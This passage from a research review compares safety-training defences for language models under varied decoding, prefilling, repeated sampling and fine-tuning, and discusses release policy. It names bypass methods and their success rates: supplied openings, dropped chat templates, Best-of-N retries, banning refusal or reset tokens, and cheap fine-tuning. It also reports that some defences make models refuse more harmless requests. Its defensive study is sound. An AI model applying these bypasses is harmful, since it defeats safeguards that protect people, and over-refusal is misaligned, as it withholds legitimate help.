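With 5 to 40 harmful tokens supplied, the original Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 42 to 57% of the time and the retrained one 2.8 to 4.5%. Qi and colleagues also ran the 2023 generation-exploitation attack, which gives the most direct evidence on whether refusals hold across decoding settings. Its success rate fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct, the set used in the original attack, but only from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI, where about 37 of 330 requests still drew harmful answers. Retraining reduced the model's general quality only slightly. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

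Beyer and colleagues' later test of this model was less flattering, since 9% of plain requests got a harmful answer within 1,000 samples.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, argue that one change of direction per example is too few. They keep the recovery examples and add a term that trains the model to produce a refusal word, "sorry", after every token of the harmful answer:

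−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | request, harmful tokens before t)

A harmful answer of 200 tokens now gives 200 lessons. The training data had 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions.

The added term mattered most for disguised requests. One attack on Llama 3 70B removed the chat template and rephrased the request as a text to complete. Recovery examples alone cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 25%, and combining them with the added term cut it to 4%. Against an attack that hid the request in a programming task, recovery examples alone didn't help (86% before, 88% after), but the combination cut the rate to 21.5%. The method also worked on top of Meta's safety training. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, attack success without the chat template fell from 90% to 5.5%.

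Those figures all come from greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues describe the results as stable across sampling strategies, but they show this only in a plot.

This defense might survive plain sampling but could fail under other decoding settings. Suppose the trained model gives the refusal word a 2% chance at each step of a harmful answer. Under plain sampling, a 200-token answer would avoid the word only about 1.8% of the time (0.98^200). But greedy decoding never picks a token with a 2% chance, and top-p at 0.95 removes it whenever another token has at least 95%. A model that relied on such small chances would therefore look safer when tested without truncation than it is at many default settings. A user of an open-weight model could also ban the word.

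The method initially raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest requests to the training data lowered that share to 18.0%, but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers measured the 18.0% on the remaining XSTest requests, so it may not hold for other kinds of borderline request.

Preference training can have a similar effect. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* changes the model's behavior further into an answer than standard DPO does, and it also improved resistance to prefilling.

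### A learned reset

A model that starts a harmful answer and then refuses has already shown the user part of that answer. Zhang and colleagues instead add a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software discards everything the model wrote before it and returns only what follows.

Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model sees a request and the unsafe start of an answer, and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. After this stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the test requests. The second stage uses DPO to train the model to prefer an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe answer over the full unsafe answer. To discourage needless resets, it also trains the model to prefer a safe answer with no reset over one that resets and becomes unsafe. After this stage, the model reset on 49.9% of the requests.

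The comparison models had the same base and the same training data (1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general ones) but no reset token. Moving from greedy decoding to one answer sampled at T = 1 raised the unsafe rate from 5.2% to 14.4% for the ordinary Llama and from 1.5% to 2.8% for the Llama with the reset. When the researchers drew ten answers per request, the ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the one with the reset. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were over 80% without the reset and 39% with it.

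So ten attempts at the improved Llama succeeded on about as many requests as one attempt at the ordinary one. The improvement is real, but it does little to stop someone who can send a request ten times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety under sampling remains far from what users expect.

The results are harder to generalize for two reasons. The experiment started from base models given a small amount of safety training, which are much weaker than the chat models that companies release. Llama Guard 2 also both selected the training examples and judged the answers, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard 2 rates as safe.

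General quality did not drop with the reset. The Llama scored 7.12 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 6.68 without the reset. On the safety requests, the reset delayed the first visible word by about one second and reduced throughput by about 12%. Resets were very rare in the non-safety tests.

The defense depends on who controls the token. Lowering its score with a logit bias of −20 doubled the model's rate of unsafe responses. The researchers assume a provider blocks customers from doing this, which is reasonable for a hosted service. But anyone who downloads the weights can ban the token outright, or read the text the software was supposed to discard.

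### Breaking the internal process

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train on the model's activations rather than the wording of its refusals. They run a frozen copy of the model and a copy in training on the same harmful text, and compare their activations in chosen layers. The first loss is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, with negative values counted as zero. It falls to zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, and the model can then no longer use them to continue the harmful answer. The second loss is the distance between the two copies' activations on text where the model's behavior should stay the same, such as ordinary conversations and existing refusals. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and moves gradually to an even split.

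A safety-trained model seldom produces harmful text on request, so some training examples contain a harmful answer without the request that prompted it. The method therefore targets the harmful answer itself, regardless of what led the model to write it.

Prefilling is a natural test of this idea. The attack success rate under prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 95.0% to 4.9% for Mistral 7B. When the researchers forced an agent to begin its reply with a function call, which resembles the forced tool use that some APIs offer, harmful actions fell by more than 80%. MT-Bench scores barely changed (8.05 to 8.00 for Llama), but refusals in a test of ordinary user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

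A small classifier that read the activations at every generated token, and stopped the answer when it detected harm, worked nearly as well as circuit breakers, which change the activations. The classifier lowered Llama's average ASR in five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, with the same rate of refused conversations. No test included an attacker who knew about the classifier. Reading the activations at an inserted assistant-turn marker, as in *Any-Depth Alignment*, might make it more accurate. However, such a classifier is separate from the model's weights.

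Later tests found more weaknesses. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate by directly optimizing the numbers that represent the input, though he notes that this might not carry over to realistic attacks. Beyer and colleagues got harmful answers to 13% of plain requests within 1,000 samples. The most relevant result is in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), where Best-of-N sampling, with small random edits to each request, succeeded on 56% of requests to the Llama model with circuit breakers. Schwinn is a co-author of all three critical papers, and the last one proposes a rival defense, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful. Still, a model that resists prefilling about 97% of the time can evidently produce harmful answers when requests are retried.

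### Searching for the worst inputs

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail, then trains the model on them. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier versions searched too close to a small, fixed set of requests. The resulting models resist optimized attacks but may comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or another language.

Their method, distributional adversarial training, builds its data backwards. It starts with a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write requests that would naturally lead to it. From 1,000 candidates for each kind of harm, the researchers keep the 16 that work best against the model in training, 1,600 in total. Training then minimizes

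max over δ of [log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)] + λ × KL penalty

Here x is the model's numerical representation of the request, and δ is the most damaging change to that representation. The KL penalty keeps the model's behavior on harmless conversations close to the original.

On 100 JailbreakBench requests, the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 33% to 2% under repeated sampling of the plain request, and from 99% to 0% under Best-of-N sampling. The share of requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded fell from 100% to 36%, compared with 77% under the next-best defense.

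In the comparison models, training with δ on ordinary requests was enough to bring both sampling results to 0%, while training on the diffusion model's requests without δ left Best-of-N at 88%. So the protection against retries comes from the worst-case search around each request. The diffusion model's requests mainly helped against a fifth attack, cutting its ASR from 88% to 32%, but that attack uses the same diffusion technique that produced the training data. The 36% may therefore be worse against a new kind of rewording.

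The training made both models refuse many more harmless requests. Llama answered 46.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 66.0%, and Qwen2.5-14B also answered 46.4%, down from 74.8%. Llama's scores on knowledge tests changed little, but Qwen lost 4.6 points on simple science questions.

### The results side by side

The table shows ASR before and after training, or only after training where no matching baseline exists. A blank means the studies above include no published figure for that combination.

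| Method and model | Changed sampling settings | Repeated sampling | Prefilling | Harmless requests refused | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery examples, Llama 2 7B Chat | 54.9 → 11.3% (2023 attack) | 9% (1,000 answers) | 57.0 → 4.5% (40 tokens) | | win rate 51.8 → 49.5% |
| Refusal at any position, Llama 3 70B | | | 0% (one opening only) | 18.8 → 64.0%, or 18.0% with borderline data | average 81.9 → 81.4 |
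| Learned reset, Llama 3 8B | 14.4 → 2.8% (T = 1) | 66 → 16% (10 answers) | 85.0 → 2.6% | | MT-Bench 6.68 → 7.12 |
| Circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B Instruct | | 33 → 13% plain, 99 → 56% edited | 84.9 → 3.3% | 2.2 → 6.2% | MT-Bench 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Distributional adversarial training, Llama 3 8B Instruct | | 33 → 2% plain, 99 → 0% edited | | 34.0 → 53.6% | MMLU 63.8 → 63.9% |

No entry isolates the effect of a temperature above 1, although some APIs accept values up to 2. The columns also mix different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The refusal figures are especially hard to compare because XSTest consists of requests chosen to look dangerous, while the test of circuit breakers used ordinary conversations.

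An obvious experiment is to combine adversarial training, which has the best results on retries, with recovery examples and circuit breakers, which have the best results on prefilling. Adversarial training acts mostly on the request, while the other two act on the answer once it has gone wrong. Their drawbacks might also add up, and a model that already declines half of XSTest's harmless requests can't decline many more and still be useful.

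### Does unlearned knowledge return?

Unlearning is a useful test case because the tester knows which facts should be gone and can check each answer against them. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) drew 200 answers per question from models that had supposedly forgotten such facts. Its measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, leak@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k answers reveals the fact, so it corresponds to ASR@N.

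The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, at T = 1.0 without truncation. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
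| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

LoUK appears to work when the model gives one answer but not when it gives 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the retrained model in the second row weakens that claim. It never saw the facts, yet at least one of its 128 answers was right for 62.2% of the questions, presumably because of lucky guesses and a lenient automatic check. NPO's 74.5% is clearly above that baseline, so some knowledge probably survived. BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored no higher than the retrained model. Studies of refusals have a similar problem when a judge's false positives accumulate over many samples, but they seldom include a baseline that would reveal it.

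Truncation affected leakage on TOFU more than temperature did. At T = 1.0 with top-p at 0.2, leakage hardly grew as more answers were sampled, but it did grow at T = 0.2 without truncation. This makes sense because a top-p of 0.2 usually leaves only the most likely token, so it amounts to greedy decoding. An operator who sets a strict top-p hides the leak from users but doesn't remove it from the model.

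On WMDP, which tests hazardous biological knowledge, a model trained with the unlearning method RMU leaked almost none of that knowledge at low sampling settings but clearly leaked some at temperature 1.0 without truncation. With NPO, another unlearning method, the model leaked nothing at any setting, but only because the training had reduced its output to gibberish.

RULE, the researchers' own method, penalizes the worst samples instead of the average. After an ordinary round of unlearning, it samples many answers to every question, adds those that reveal the fact to the material to be forgotten, and trains again. It then repeats the cycle with the updated model. This resembles the 2023 proposal to train on varied samples. Penalizing randomness in the model's output did not help here. NPO with such a penalty leaked on 76.4% of questions when 128 answers were sampled per question.

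RULE kept the model's other knowledge intact. Its 4.1% is far below the 62.2% of a model that never learned the facts, so RULE taught the model to avoid the right answers, not to forget them. Avoidance would be enough for refusals. On a set of news articles, though, RULE's advantage nearly disappeared, with a score of 0.50 at 16 answers compared with 0.54 for BLUR-NPO.

No one seems to have tried this kind of training on refusals. It would need a judge that can reliably pick out harmful answers from thousands, which is harder than checking for an author's name. If the judge wrongly flagged safe answers, those errors would also affect the training.

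### A low rate is not zero

Training can lower the probability of an unwanted answer, but a finite number of samples without one can't show that the probability is zero. By the 3/n rule, if none of 200 sampled answers to a question reveals a fact, each new answer could still have a 1.5% chance of revealing it. The 0% attack success rate for adversarial training under Best-of-N sampling comes from 100 requests, so the attack could still succeed on about 3% of such requests.

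Extrapolation doesn't reliably show how much a model would leak over a larger number of answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a power law to each method's leakage. For RULE, the fitted curve gives 3.0% at 128 answers and about 8% at a million, but the measured figure at 128 is 4.1%, so the curve underestimates leakage even within the range of the data.

Training on the worst samples has a similar limit, because it can't correct failures that don't appear in the samples drawn. It should reduce the failure rate to roughly one over the number of samples the developer can draw, but an attacker who can draw more may still find failures.

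## What follows for the release of a model?

Training makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't rule them out, and sampling and decoding settings affect how often they appear. A developer therefore has to decide who may change those settings, and that decision limits which safety claims the developer can support after release.

### Who controls the settings

Anyone who downloads a model's weights controls all of its decoding settings. The developer can recommend a temperature and a system prompt but can't enforce either. The developer can also release filters that check requests and answers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily disable them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training is the only safeguard that still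 applies once the weights are public. The framework comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

With an API, the provider sets the permitted range of sampling settings, and customers choose within it and usually write the system prompt. In a finished product, such as a bank's support assistant, the operator fixes the settings and the prompt, and users control only what they write and how often they try.

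The claims in this table are examples with invented numbers:

| Release | Who chooses the settings | A claim that tests could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | whoever runs the model | The highest ASR@100 in tests of ten configurations was 60%. |
| API | customers, within the provider's limits | ASR@100 was at most 5% at every permitted setting tested. |
| Finished product | the operator | ASR@100 was 1% in the deployed configuration, with filters on. |

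The product's operator can make the strongest safety claim, but it no longer holds once the operator changes the model version, the prompt or the inference software. An API provider's claim doesn't cover customers whose system prompts the provider never tested. For downloadable weights, the developer can report only the worst result it found, and users may find a worse one.

### Do decoding settings matter if fine-tuning is cheap?

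The public dispute is mainly about whether developers should release weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favor closed frontier models, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favor open ones. Both sides argue mostly about fine-tuning and seldom mention temperature or truncation. But their evidence can support two opposite views of how much decoding settings matter.

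On one view, decoding settings add little risk, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of compute. Some models are trained to resist such tampering, but the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this resistance. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may not need to train a model at all, since people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

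The next table compares some earlier results. They come from different models, requests and judges, so only the large differences are informative.

| Change | Effort | Harmful answers or lost refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding to T = 2.0, average of seven models | one setting | 12.3 → 15.2% not refused |
| Chat template removed, Llama 3 8B | one omission | 0 → 50% |
| Opening supplied, Qwen3-2507 235B, 115 attempts | a few words | 0.6 → 96.6% |
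| Fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 examples, six steps | 1.5 → 87.9% |

Changing the temperature alone is weak compared with fine-tuning. Supplying the opening of the model's answer can work about as well as fine-tuning and needs no training, though the answers may be of lower quality.

The stronger a model's refusal, the more it costs to get a harmful answer by repeated sampling. At the prices Broadwater reports, each answer costs about $0.00008, including the cost of judging it. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, it takes about 300 attempts, or 3 cents, to have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The same odds take 30,000 attempts and $2.50 if the chance per answer is 1 in 10,000, and three million attempts and about $250 if it is 1 in a million. That last figure is more than Lermen and colleagues spent on removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model.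 Answers from a model that large would cost more, so fine-tuning would become cheaper than sampling after fewer attempts.

The opposite view starts from people who would never fine-tune a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary users as people who don't modify weights and rely on existing inference software and published bypass tools. Such users can still easily change a temperature or load the wrong chat template without thinking about safety.

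This argument is stronger for the template than for the temperature, which barely changes the average within its usual range. An accidental change also does little harm if nobody sends a harmful request. It is more serious when an operator accidentally breaks the template of a model that serves the public, because any hostile users then get a model with weaker safeguards without having to tamper with it.

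Fine-tuning can cause accidents too, since even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. Their point weakens the second view in cases where users want harmful answers, but not where an operator makes a mistake.

Model size also matters. Most of the cost figures come from models released in 2023. According to Tse and colleagues, the largest open-weight models now take a lot of compute and expertise to serve or fine-tune. Many people will therefore use them through a hosting company, where they can often change sampling settings but not the weights. For those users, the host's limits on temperature and prefilling matter more than the price of fine-tuning.

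Closed models don't avoid the problem entirely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights is misdirected, because commercial providers sell fine-tuning too. It cites a 2024 experiment in which ten adversarial examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* replies that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The two prices don't support the claim about cost, though they come from different models and attacks. The irreversibility claim is stronger, since a provider can close a fine-tuning service but can't take back downloaded weights.

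Whether decoding settings matter therefore depends on the user. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. By that standard, sensitivity to temperature adds almost no risk from a determined attacker who can run and fine-tune the model. For operators and customers of hosting companies, the risk is real and mostly avoidable. Sensitivity to decoding settings is a weak argument against releasing weights, but a good reason to release them with a tested configuration.

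### What model cards recommend

A model card is the page where a developer describes a model and how to run it. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the Hugging Face user PhilippeEiffel quotes the settings recommended for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on reasoning tasks with thinking mode off: temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The user found that two sections of the card give different settings, so two operators could both follow the card and run different configurations. A recommended temperature other than 1.0 is also ambiguous unless the card gives the order in which sampling steps are applied, because inference engines differ in that order.

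Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses, which conflicts with Qwen's recommended temperature of 1.0. A lower temperature would make a model more consistent, but it might not reduce harmful answers, since the models Larsen tested complied with harmful requests least often at 1.0. He also ran his tests without top-p or top-k, so he didn't measure flip rates under the truncation Qwen recommends.

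It matters to operators whether the developer measured safety at the settings it recommends. The tested and recommended settings can differ, as they did after Meta stopped recommending Llama 2's safety prompt. There is also little public evidence of thorough testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found nothing in public documents to suggest that leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Without safety results at the recommended settings, operators have to measure refusals themselves.

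### What the EU code and developers' frameworks require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. Most of the models in the temperature experiments have fewer than 30 billion parameters and are probably too small to be covered.

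The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", which means working systematically to bring out the full range of what a model can do. The code's examples are adjusting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but they do not include temperature, top-p or top-k.

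The code's general rules still seem to cover these settings. When developers test a model, they must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse it, and must also match how they expect customers to use it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its temperature or supply the opening of its response, so testing such a model only at its default settings would hardly meet the first requirement. The code also lists model configurations as a possible source of systemic risk.

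Elicitation tests mainly measure how much a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise describes the aim as testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is, so under the code, evaluators should look for refusals that have this effect. A separate part of the code covers how often safeguards fail. Developers must check that their safeguards hold under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, and must take into account how they release the model.

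The EU's reporting rules would reveal some of the decoding configuration. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes the system prompt, how the evaluators elicited the model, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can request more. Five samples can help the office interpret a result but are too few to reliably show rare failures. If 1% of answers are harmful, five random answers will contain none 95% of the time.

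The frameworks and practices of leading developers are no more specific about decoding. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI calls for worst-case tests before an open release and lists fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and backdoors, but not decoding settings. It also doesn't include decoding settings among the changes that should trigger new tests, such as new training data, new tools or a different release mode.

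The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers' published evaluations with the EU code's elicitation rules. At least one developer had reported pass@5 results for some weapons-related tests. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so it is the capability version of ASR@5. Developers who already report pass@5 for capabilities could report refusals the same way.

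### Choices before release

Documenting the defaults is the measure that takes the least effort. A developer can publish one set of recommended settings, including the chat template, system prompt and order of truncation rules, and report safety results for that set. It can also ship the template and settings as files that inference software loads automatically, so that an operator who changes nothing gets the tested configuration. The developer should test again whenever it changes the defaults, as it would after changing the model.

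The next step is to test the model across the range of conditions available to users. For an API, these are the settings the provider accepts. With downloadable weights, users can also omit the chat template, write the opening of the model's response, or fine-tune the model, so the tests should include these changes.

Filters outside the model help with hosted models because they check the text, whatever settings produced it. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful and a filter independently stops 95% of harmful answers. The chance of at least one harmful answer getting through in 100 attempts then falls from 63% to about 5%, though it rises to 39% over 1,000 attempts. A real filter may miss the same kind of answer every time, and it would then offer no protection on requests that lead to such answers. Limiting repeated attempts would still help on those requests.

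A provider can also limit the controls, though this has some drawbacks for customers and outside testers. In Howard and colleagues' tests, more than half of the refusals lost at T = 2.0 were lost only when the temperature rose above 1.0, so a cap at 1.0 would prevent much of that loss and still let operators choose greedy decoding. The provider would also have to block prefilling, because a model continues a harmful prefilled opening more reliably at low temperatures.

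None of these limits holds once the weights are released, so the order of release matters. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only through an API, its developer can see which settings customers choose and where refusals fail, and can still retrain it.

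Developers of open-weight models can also remove dangerous material from the training data. No temperature or opening can bring out knowledge that a model never acquired, except by a lucky guess. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies but was ineffective in one attempt on gpt-oss. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent simpler behavior such as toxic language, and a model without the knowledge can still use a dangerous document that a user gives it.
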